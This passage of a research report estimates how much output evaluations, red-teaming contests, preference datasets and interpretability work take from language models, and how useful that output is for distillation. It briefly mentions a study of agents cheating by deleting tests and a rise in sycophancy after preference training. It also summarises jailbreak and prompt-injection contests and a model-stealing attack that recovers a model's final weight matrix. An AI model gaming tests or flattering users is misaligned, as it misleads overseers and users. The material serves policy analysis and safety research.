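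Dollar figures are a much less reliable guide to output volume. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the cost of a full run on Fable 5 at $9,940. That would buy 199 million tokens if it were all spent on output, more than twice the 85 million implied by the September comparison. The index changed between the two dates, but input tokens probably account for a large part of the difference.

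The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardized comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, has the same problem. Its builders reported that it cost about $40,000, and the total had risen to about $46,000 for 242 runs by the time Ndzomga collected the data. In each run, one agent works through one whole benchmark. Ndzomga's cost table covers 204 runs on seven of the benchmarks. With one attempt per task, those runs contain about 23,000 attempts.

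The dollar total covers processed tokens, so converting it to generated tokens requires assumptions about prices and caching. At the rates of the 20-step run ($2.65 without caching or $0.68 with it, for 10,000 generated tokens), $46,000 pays for 170 to 680 million generated tokens. Counting attempts gives a figure in the same range, since 23,000 attempts at 10,000 tokens each come to 230 million. Cheap models could push the true number higher. Ndzomga found that costs on one coding benchmark ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, depending on the model and scaffold.

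| Evaluation | Attempts | Generated tokens | Where the token count comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench, one agent | About 1,000 | 50 million | Researchers' estimate |
| Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 6,252 (current version) | 10.3 million | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 6,252 (current version) | 54.3 million | Artificial Analysis |
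| Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | Earlier version | About 85 million | Ratio to Fable 5.1 |
| Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | Earlier version | 143.7 million | Artificial Analysis |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, all agents | About 23,000 on seven benchmarks | 170 to 680 million | Converted from $46,000 |

The leaderboard's total is large because it covers many agents. A single agent that attempted each of the 982 tasks on those seven benchmarks once, at 10,000 tokens per task, would generate about 10 million tokens. That is about the amount used to teach a student model competition mathematics.

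### How many attempts a comparison needs

Small differences between models are expensive to detect. Suppose two models each succeed about half the time, and a researcher wants to know whether one is really 3 percentage points better. By the usual standard, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists (80% power). The number of attempts needed per model is then

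n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the success rate and d the difference. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of one pass-or-fail result, and the 2 is there because both models' scores are uncertain. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, the result is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,356 attempts. At 10,000 generated tokens each, that is about 44 million tokens per model.

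| Difference to detect | Independent attempts per model | Generated tokens per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 3.9 million |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 15.7 million |
| 3 points | 4,356 | 43.6 million |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 392 million |

The amount of text needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as much text. A cap on outputs may therefore allow enough text for a rough comparison but not for a precise one.

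The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. If a task is too hard for a model, all ten attempts at it will probably fail, and the last nine failures add little information about the model's general ability. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike the results on one task are, from 0 (no more alike than results on different tasks) to 1 (always the same).

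The cheating study has 5,000 attempts, 50 on each of 100 tasks. If ρ is 0.5, an illustrative value, they are equivalent to 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196, independent attempts. The team would need more tasks rather than more repeats, which would hardly help because with 100 tasks the equivalent number can never rise above 200 (100 ÷ 0.5).

By this calculation, most agent benchmarks are too small to detect small differences between agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and five attempts at each give 445 attempts per agent. With the same ρ, these are equivalent to about 148 independent attempts, enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points.

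The requirement is lower when both models attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out of the comparison. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, each model needs only half as many attempts, one at each of 2,178 different tasks. Repeats count fully toward the required number of attempts when the researcher only wants to know how a model behaves on those particular tasks, and they are the only way to catch a rare behavior on any one task. A reviewer who sees ten repeats in a research plan needs to know which question the team is asking to judge whether they are wasteful.

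### What the text is worth for training

The solved coding and reasoning tasks would be most useful to a copier. In a coding benchmark such as FrontierCode, each record contains a realistic problem, the agent's commands and edits, and tests that show whether the solution works. These give the copier a prompt, a worked example and a grade. A copier that also has the test environment can reuse it for reinforcement learning. Finished documents from AA-Briefcase would be useful for similar reasons, though their quality is harder to check than whether code runs.

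Multiple-choice answers are nearly useless for distillation. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so if all 30,000 questions in *Proof of Time* had four options, one model's complete set of answers would carry at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. The useful part is the reasoning behind each answer, which is hidden. But when Ye and colleagues let the model work as an agent, it could explore the evidence with commands and Python code, and a researcher who saved those steps would have better training data than the answers alone.

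Two evaluations with the same token count can differ greatly in how useful their outputs are for distillation. AA-Omniscience contributes almost half the attempts in the current index, but its records are answers to factual questions. The 396 FrontierCode attempts contain complete programming work. A team that needs only the scores may not have to export either set of outputs.

Much of the valuable kind of output is already public. For *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 21,000 agent runs on three benchmarks, with each run labeled as a success or failure. The agents used models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Shi and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually come with example runs, and that their leaderboards accumulate more as people submit results. At 10,000 generated tokens per run, their collection would hold about 210 million tokens. They needed it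 to make evaluation cheaper, but a copier could train a model on the same records.

### Running fewer tasks

Ndzomga proposes to shorten evaluations by leaving out tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails, because they barely help show which agent is better. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's pass rate, so it is highest at 50%. The method keeps only tasks on which 30% to 70% of earlier attempts succeeded. On the benchmarks where it was practical, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

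The shorter version still ranks agents well. Across several tests, including some with new agents and unfamiliar scaffolds, rankings from the best selection methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmark. In the least favorable test, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order.

Predictions of absolute scores worsened much more than predictions of rankings. The best methods explained 90% of the variation in full scores under easy conditions but only 54% when Ndzomga predicted larger random groups of unseen agents. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a safety researcher who has to report how often a model cheats needs the right rate, and a set of tasks chosen for medium difficulty can't be assumed to give it.

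The method also needs earlier results, so somebody has to run a new benchmark in full first. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full version when models' abilities change substantially, which happens often in 2026. Some benchmarks have too few medium tasks, such as SciCode, which had only four among its 65 scientific programming problems. The method may also reduce the number of tokens by a smaller share than the number of tasks, if agents solve many of the discarded tasks quickly.

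### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop an agent once its result looks certain. They trained two small classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After every step, the classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and how long ago the agent last edited a file. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the evaluator ends the run and records the predicted result.

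One example is a 45-step run in which an agent repaired a fault in how a program wrote file paths. The agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. Someone who knew the correct solution could have stopped the run at step 23 and recorded the same result.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on agents that the classifiers had not seen. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they ran the test twice, first leaving the agent's model out of the training data and then leaving out its scaffold.

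| Benchmark | Output tokens saved | Average change in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 28.7% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, unfamiliar model | 27.9% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, unfamiliar scaffold | 17.4% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 29.4% | 0.9 points |

Input tokens fell by more, between 29% and 44%, because the last steps of a run re-read the most. The method therefore cuts the bill by a larger share than it cuts the text a copier could use. A lower confidence threshold saved 70% of output tokens on SWE-bench Verified but changed success rates by an average of 4.1 points.

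Errors of one or two points matter when the difference being measured is only three, and some agents had larger errors than average. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, early stopping lowered one agent's success rate by 4.6 points. Rankings changed little, with correlations of at least 0.959, so this method too is better at ranking agents than at measuring their success rates.

A team could combine the two approaches. If the savings multiplied, 21% to 46% of the original output would remain, and Fable 5.1's 143.7 million tokens would fall to between 30 and 67 million. This estimate is optimistic, because much of the index consists of single questions with no later steps to skip, and nobody has shown that the methods work equally well together.

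In the cheating study, early stopping could cut out the behavior the team is looking for. An agent that fixes a bug at step 23 might delete an inconvenient test at step 40, but a classifier trained on success and failure would have ended the run before then. The team could instead run a small pilot and drop versions of the instructions that don't change the model's behavior. Dropping two of the five versions would save up to 20 million tokens without cutting any run short.

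## How much output red-teaming and preference-data collection generate

Red-teamers keep trying until the model misbehaves or they run out of time, so the volume of output depends on how many people take part and how persistent they are, whereas an evaluator can work out the number of attempts in advance. In one month of 2025, a public contest drew 1.8 million attempts, or about 900 million generated tokens at 500 tokens per response. Most of that text would be of little help to anyone training a copy of the model. Preference data is a harder case because people often collect it to train models. A typical preference dataset contains about 50 million tokens of finished answers.

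The 500-token figure is an assumption. Chatbot answers average 305 tokens in one large dataset described below and have a median of 691 in another. Refusals are usually shorter, while an agent that uses several tools before replying may write more, so the estimated total for any one campaign could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Human red-teamers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two human tests of a safeguard that screens Claude's inputs and outputs. In the first, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts.

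A public demonstration in February 2025 gives a rough way to convert hours of red-teaming into chats. Within about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with Claude in about 3,700 hours, or about 81 an hour. At that rate, the first test would have involved about 243,000 chats, though its participants had two months and may have worked more slowly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming for a later version of the safeguard, or about 138,000 chats at the same rate.

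Public contests can attract more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest from March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held it with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

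A later Gray Swan contest was smaller. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 chats by 464 people against 13 models, after removing duplicates. Participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to ask for a ruling, and they asked for only 67,634. About three quarters of the output therefore came from practice, and a budget based only on formal submissions would leave it out.

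| Campaign | Participants | Attempts | Generated tokens at 500 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two-month test | 183 | 243,000 (estimated from hours) | 120 million |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, 2025 | 339 | 300,000 | 150 million |
| Anthropic, later version, 2026 | Not stated | 138,000 (estimated from hours) | 69 million |
| Gray Swan and UK institute, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 900 million |
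| Gray Swan, 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 136 million |

Each participant accounted for a small share of this output, on average about 900 attempts, or 450,000 tokens, in the 2025 contest and about 585 attempts in the later one. A limit on individual users would hardly affect most participants, although Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and they may have used far more than average. The organizer, however, runs every attempt through its own platform. If participants divided their efforts evenly among the models, the 2025 contest generated about 41 million tokens per model, similar to what one model writes in a large benchmark run.

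### Automated red-teaming

The automated tests that accompanied these campaigns were smaller than the campaigns themselves, although automated red-teaming can in principle generate far more output than people do. Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the safeguard, which makes 20,000 responses, or 10 million tokens. Gray Swan and the UK institute selected 4,700 attacks from their contest and replayed them on 19 models. One pass takes 89,300 attempts, or about 45 million tokens.

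The volume grows because a developer has to test again whenever it changes a model or its safeguards. About 20 passes through the 4,700 attacks would match the volume of the entire human contest. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar benchmark of 2,679 attacks, and running it once on 13 models takes about 34,800 attempts. A team that did this every week for a year would make 1.8 million attempts without recruiting any red-teamers.

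Automated grading adds more output. In its demonstration, Anthropic had Claude grade answers by comparing them with the output of an internal model without safeguards. In the 2026 contest, a model scored the agent's final reply in 34 of the 41 scenarios. These grades can be very short, though the grader may reason at length first.

### Why most red-teaming text is poor training data

Only about 3% of attempts succeeded in each of the two Gray Swan contests. In most of the rest, the model presumably refused or kept to its rules. A student model trained on refusals learns to refuse, which is useless to a copier who wants the teacher's skills. Some failed attacks on agents still produce useful text, because an agent that ignores the attack may go on to complete the user's real task competently.

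But the tasks hardly vary. The 2025 contest had about 41,000 attempts for each of its 44 scenarios, and Anthropic's demonstration had 37,500 chats for each of its eight questions. OpenThoughts found it useful to collect 16 answers to the same question, far fewer than in either case. A copier would get more from a few thousand varied coding problems than from the whole contest, even though the contest generated many times as much text.

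The successes are sensitive because of their content. A single 500-token answer may give someone detailed enough instructions to make a chemical weapon without training any model. A volume limit can't prevent this, because a harmful answer takes no more tokens than a harmless one. The number of successes also depends on what the researchers are testing. With the safeguard off, 86% of Anthropic's 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with it on. The unprotected run therefore had about 8,600 successes, almost exactly as many as the 2026 contest had in 27 times as many attempts.

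Organizers already restrict this material by its content. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all against an open Qwen model, and none of them worked on a closed model. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and only the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

### How large preference datasets are

Developers use preference data to train models to give answers that people like, and researchers use it to study what people or other models reward. A dataset can contain responses, judgments of them, or both.

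Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, then the largest general set of this kind. For each of 63,967 prompts, they collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. This produced 255,864 responses averaging 305 tokens, or 78 million tokens in total. The models in the pool wrote an average of only 4.6 million tokens each.

The dataset contains 340,025 pairs. Multiplying that by two responses per pair and 305 tokens per response gives 207 million tokens, nearly three times the real figure, because four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, which counts each response up to three times. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the amount of text unless the researchers also report how many responses they collected per prompt.

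In an arena, users put a question to two anonymous models, read both answers and vote. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French government's arena had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French conversations from the site in which a user picked a winner. The median response was 691 tokens long, so at two answers per conversation the total is about 190 million tokens. The true total is probably higher, since a few very long answers would raise the average above the median. Spread over 116 models, 190 million tokens is only about 1.6 million each.

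LMArena (2025), which runs the best-known site of this type, released about 140,000 votes with the full conversations. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 135,634 votes on 53 models in that release, or about 136 million tokens at two responses per vote and 500 tokens per response. The paper also uses a log of 1,799,991 votes from 2023 and 2024, but takes the text it analyzes from smaller releases. On the same assumptions, the responses in that log would come to about 1.8 billion tokens.

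Newer sets can be much larger because programs build them. For *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built pairs to teach a model to call software tools correctly. They took the good responses from an existing dataset and had six small open models attempt the same calls, expecting plenty of natural mistakes. This yielded 9.65 million candidate pairs, of which they kept about 4.5 million after removing duplicates and responses that matched the reference. A tool call is short, often just a function name and a few values. If each averaged 100 tokens, the small models wrote 965 million tokens.

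| Dataset | Prompts or conversations | Responses per prompt | Tokens per response | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | 63,967 | 4 | 305 (average) | 78 million |
| LMArena release, 2025 | 135,634 | 2 | 500 (assumed) | 136 million |
| compar:IA, conversations with a winner, 2026 | 137,293 | 2 | 691 (median) | 190 million |
| TOUMAII, 2026 | 9.65 million candidate pairs | 1 new response per pair | 100 (assumed) | 965 million |

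None of the small models' output in the last row came from a closed model, so a limit on closed models would not have affected it. The rejected responses in such a set are also deliberate mistakes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe in which the stronger model writes the bad answer and the weaker model writes the good one, so that a reward model can't just learn to recognize the stronger model. Someone distilling the stronger model would have no reason to imitate its bad answers.

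### Fifty thousand pairs

Collecting 50,000 preference pairs would be ordinary for a team studying how people judge a closed model's answers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists public sets of 44,218 and just over 55,000 pairs, and *Nemotron-Cascade* used 82,000 to train a reward model. Pötzsch and colleagues had 4.5 million pairs available but used no more than 50,000 in each training run.

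If the closed model writes both responses and each has 500 tokens, the calculation is

50,000 pairs × 2 responses × 500 tokens = 50 million tokens.

The cheating study also generated 50 million tokens but exported only a fifth of them. A team collecting preference data has to export all 50 million, because people need to see the answers to compare them. If the model reasoned before each answer and four fifths of its output was hidden, it would generate 250 million tokens to supply those 50 million.

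The study's design can change the total a lot. If the team generated four responses per prompt and compared every possible pair, it would need only 8,334 prompts and about 17 million tokens, though pairs that share a response provide less information than separate ones. If it generated two new responses for each pair and discarded as many pairs as Pötzsch and colleagues did, it would need about 107,000 pairs to end up with 50,000, which would take 107 million tokens.

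Fifty million tokens is five times as much text as the thousand reasoning traces from which a student model learned competition mathematics. If the prompts were everyday questions, training on the answers wouldn't have the same effect, because they would contain little of the long step-by-step reasoning that made those traces useful. The answers would still be good examples of how the teacher model follows instructions and explains things. Someone copying the teacher could also use the preference judgments to choose which answer in each pair to imitate.

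Arena data is also attractive because it contains real prompts, which are hard to get. On the French site, users write nearly all the prompts themselves, and fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggestions. The site publishes its data, but the license for responses from closed models (and some open ones) covers only analysis and evaluation. Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested access, and eight of the 25 who replied (32%) said they mainly used the data to train models. Those eight may have used only the prompts and the responses that the license allows them to train on. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to observe how people use the data after downloading it.

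Researchers can still have good reasons to want the text. Zilinskas and colleagues measured each answer's length, formatting and vocabulary to find out whether voters reward presentation, which they couldn't have done with the votes alone. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

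### When the model is the judge

A team can also use the closed model to judge responses that other models wrote. This requires the model to read a lot of text but return very little. If it returned only "A" or "B" for each of the 50,000 pairs, it would export 50,000 tokens, a thousandth of what the responses contain.

| What the closed model supplies for 50,000 pairs | Exported tokens |
|---|---|
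| Both responses, 500 tokens each | 50 million |
| One response, with an open model writing the other | 25 million |
| A 143-token critique of each response | 14.3 million |
| A one-token verdict on each pair | 50,000 |

The critique figure comes from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 wrote a critique of every response. The critiques averaged 143 tokens and totaled about 37 million, eight times the 4.6 million that an average model in the pool wrote as answers. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain its scores. A team that asks a judge model for reasons can therefore export more text from it than from a model that answers questions. The scores alone, four per response, would total only about a million tokens at one token each.

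A cap on processed tokens, however, would count judging as heavy use, because a judge comparing 50,000 pairs has to read all 50 million tokens of responses plus the prompts and instructions.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference set for one version of Olmo 3 contains 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 multi-turn pairs, and 125,000 pairs that needed no judge. For the last group, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights wrote every preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that the methods with and without a judge complemented each other.

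So open models can replace a closed judge for part of this work, though the choice of method matters. The sycophancy paper found that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after preference training. It also found that training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced a less sycophantic model than training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models. At least in this case, a developer that restricted the use of its models as judges might push other developers toward data with worse side effects.

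### How a verdict can train a student

A student doesn't need to see any of the teacher's writing to learn from its verdicts. The usual method goes through a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. If the rewards for two responses are r(A) and r(B), the reward model's probability that A is better is

P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

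Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probabilities to the verdicts the teacher gave. After enough examples, it can score responses the teacher never saw. The student then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

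Cui and colleagues tried this by training a reward model on GPT-4's scores and some existing preference data, then using it to train UltraLM, a chat model with 13 billion weights. This training raised UltraLM's average win rate against two older OpenAI models, across three sets of prompts, from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so part of the gain could come from UltraLM learning GPT-4's preferences. But on a sample of 266 comparisons, human judges gave the trained model an average win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it, so people evidently liked its answers too.

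The reward model helped even without changes to the student's weights. On one of the three prompt sets, the original UltraLM won 76.5% of comparisons when it wrote a single answer, and 91.5% when it wrote 16 and the reward model picked the best. The student could already write better answers than it usually did, and the scores identified them, which is probably why such short verdicts can be useful.

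Verdicts can't supply knowledge that the student lacks, and the same experiment suggests that this limit matters. UltraLM's average score on a set of question-answering benchmarks rose by only one point, from 63.3 to 64.3. Cui and colleagues say this matches the general finding that preference training makes responses more appealing but has little effect on ability. Reinforcement learning has become more important since that experiment, but in mathematics and coding the copier can often check answers automatically, so it has less need for a teacher's verdicts. Verdicts are probably most useful where good work is hard to check, such as in long reports or research plans, provided the student sometimes produces good work by itself.

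Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Such grading can produce very little output. UltraLM's training had 80 rounds of 512 answers, or 40,960 in all. If GPT-4 had scored each answer directly with a single token, it would have produced about 41,000 tokens, roughly the length of four reasoning traces.

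## What interpretability work takes out of a model

An interpretability team can take away terabytes of data about a closed model without generating any text. The researchers mostly run existing text through the model and record its activations, so they process billions of tokens and generate few. A cap on generated tokens would barely affect this work, while a cap on processed tokens would count it as very heavy use, even though processing a text does not by itself help anyone copy the model. The risk depends on what the researchers record during processing, which neither cap measures.

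### Reading without writing

A model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but must generate new tokens one at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company used this to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. One machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

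Goodfire's recording step processed about 3 billion tokens and generated none. The cheating study processed slightly fewer, 2.45 billion, but also generated 50 million. At about four bytes per token, Goodfire's text would take up 12 gigabytes, but the activations from a single layer came to about 33 terabytes even after compression.

Generated text matters more when researchers want to know what happens inside a model during a conversation or a long chain of reasoning. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 chat models answer users' prompts from public datasets and recorded activations on the answers. One 500-token answer to each of a million prompts would come to 500 million generated tokens. But researchers can often avoid generating text. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained its analysis tool on GPT-4o's activations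 over ordinary pre-training documents, then applied it to chats.

### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into more readable features. A layer's activation for one token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. The autoencoder represents the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, one feature might be active on Chinese text and another on classical Chinese.

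Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 of these networks on Google's Gemma 2 models. The procedure for each one was roughly this:

1. Run ordinary text through the model and save the activation x at one place in one layer for every token.
2. Shuffle the saved activations, in buckets of about a million, and scale them to a standard size.
3. Multiply x by an encoder matrix to get one number per feature, and set every number below a learned threshold to zero. In formula form, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ applies the threshold.
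4. Rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the features that remain, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
5. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.
6. Adjust the matrices to lower the loss, then repeat with the next batch of 4,096 activations.

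Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch for an autoencoder with 131,000 features, so training it would have taken about a day on eight chips.

The result is a list of unnamed features. To name one, researchers usually collect passages on which it is strongly active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. McDougall and colleagues checked such descriptions by asking a model to predict from them which other passages would activate the feature.

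### From petabytes to gigabytes

Each Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For 8 billion tokens, the activations at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), or 14 kilobytes per token. The project stored about 20 pebibytes in total, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. It didn't have to run the text through the model again for every autoencoder, because a single pass can record activations from many layers.

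Gemma Scope 2 was about five times as large. Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion autoencoder weights, more than 20 times as many as the five Gemma 3 models have combined.

Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again. They could also retrain an autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty whenever they wanted.

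The same arithmetic works for other models. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, each of the 80 layers passes on 8,192 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for one token at one layer | 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16 kilobytes |
| Activations for a billion tokens at one layer | 16,384 bytes × 1 billion | 16 terabytes |
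| Activations for a billion tokens at all layers | 16.4 terabytes × 80 | 1.3 petabytes |
| Dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer | 65,536 × 8,192 × 2 matrices × 2 bytes | 2.1 gigabytes |
| Dictionaries for all layers | 2.1 gigabytes × 80 | 172 gigabytes |

(Gemma Scope used four bytes per number, which is why a narrower model produced nearly as much data per token.)

A dictionary is thousands of times smaller than the activations used to train it, but a set covering every layer can take up more space than the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models. The largest of these that uses all its weights for every token has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. One set of dictionaries for that model's 64 layers, with 81,920 features per layer and a width of 5,120, would take up about 107 gigabytes. The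 dictionaries can't generate text. They only describe activations, which someone still has to run the model to produce. A security officer who looked only at file size might mistake them for a stolen model.

Small projects need far less data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated autoencoders released by others, using 50,000 activations for calibration and up to 100,000 more for the test. At 16 kilobytes each, these activations take up at most 2.5 gigabytes. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a quick check that trains an autoencoder on a million tokens, which would produce 16 gigabytes of activations. But useful dictionaries for the largest models probably can't be made with so little data. Goodfire reports that tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions.

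### What next-token probabilities gave away

A model's exact probabilities contain information about its weights. In the last step before it picks a token, the model multiplies its final activation by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the activation is a much shorter list of numbers, such as the 8,192 in the example above, so the scores can't vary independently. The pattern in how they vary reveals the model's width and, up to a mathematical transformation, the matrix.

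Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this worked on commercial models. They recovered the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, for under $20. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not extract the final matrices of those versions, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

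Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission, warned the providers they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on customers being able to both see probabilities and shift the odds of chosen tokens, and some of the proposed defenses restricted that combination. Such restrictions also hinder customers who shift the odds for legitimate reasons, such as controlling the format of an answer.

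This attack revealed little that would help someone copy a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the last layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. They left open whether such attacks were more dangerous than ordinary distillation. But the attack complicates the design of a cap. Extracting ada's final matrix cost about $4 and took up to 20 million queries, so a request limit might have caught it but a dollar limit would not have. A reviewer reading the outputs would have found nothing to worry about, because the text itself was worthless.

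### What activations add

Anyone with a model's activations can find its width without an attack, by counting the numbers in one activation vector. The final activation is also a compact form of the next-token probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per probability, the full set takes up 200 kilobytes per token, but anyone with the output matrix can compute it from 16 kilobytes of activations. If a team recorded final activations while a model was reasoning, someone with the matrix could probably reconstruct much of the reasoning that the provider hides from customers.

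Carlini and colleagues could not get past a model's last layer because they saw only its final outputs, and the earlier layers transform their inputs in ways that are hard to undo from outside. Activations may also weaken this obstacle, since a researcher who records what enters and leaves a layer can train another network to imitate it.

Interpretability researchers already do something similar to distillation for other purposes. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders on every layer of the five Gemma 3 models. A transcoder learns to imitate the part of a layer that processes each token separately, predicting that part's output from its input. The imitation is approximate and leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens, so a full set of transcoders is not a working copy of the model. It is closer to one than a set of ordinary dictionaries, because transcoders reproduce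 some of the model's computation rather than only describing the results.

### Do students learn more per token from these signals?

Matching a teacher's activations probably reduces the number of tokens needed for distillation, but by much less than the most dramatic figures suggest. In *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, for example, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 20 billion tokens while matching its activations to those of a Qwen teacher. The student averaged 65.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for a Qwen model of the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens.

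Most of that advantage wouldn't be available to somebody who had only the activations, because the student's weights were compressed versions of the teacher's and kept much of what the teacher had learned from its own training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that ordinary training is always more efficient than distillation if the compute used to pre-train the teacher is counted, but a copier doesn't have to train the teacher. Hao and colleagues also tried keeping the compressed weights and removing the activation matching, and the student then took more than twice as long to reach the same loss. That factor of about two is a better guide than a thousand to how much activations would help a copier, though it comes from one small student.

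The evidence on probabilities is mixed. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), small language models needed fewer training steps when they learned from a teacher's probabilities than from the text alone. The gain was largest on text where the next token was hard to predict. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) reports a consistent gain for a Qwen model with four billion weights when it learned from the whole distribution instead of the score of one sampled token. In the image-classification experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), much of the benefit of a teacher disappeared when the student was given only the teacher's chosen label.

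Agent tasks may be an exception. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on a teacher with records of earlier attempts in its context. Students trained on sampled tokens retained 84.2% of the improvement the teacher got from those records, and students trained on full probabilities retained 82.0%. This may be because an agent's next command is often nearly certain, in which case the other probabilities add little.

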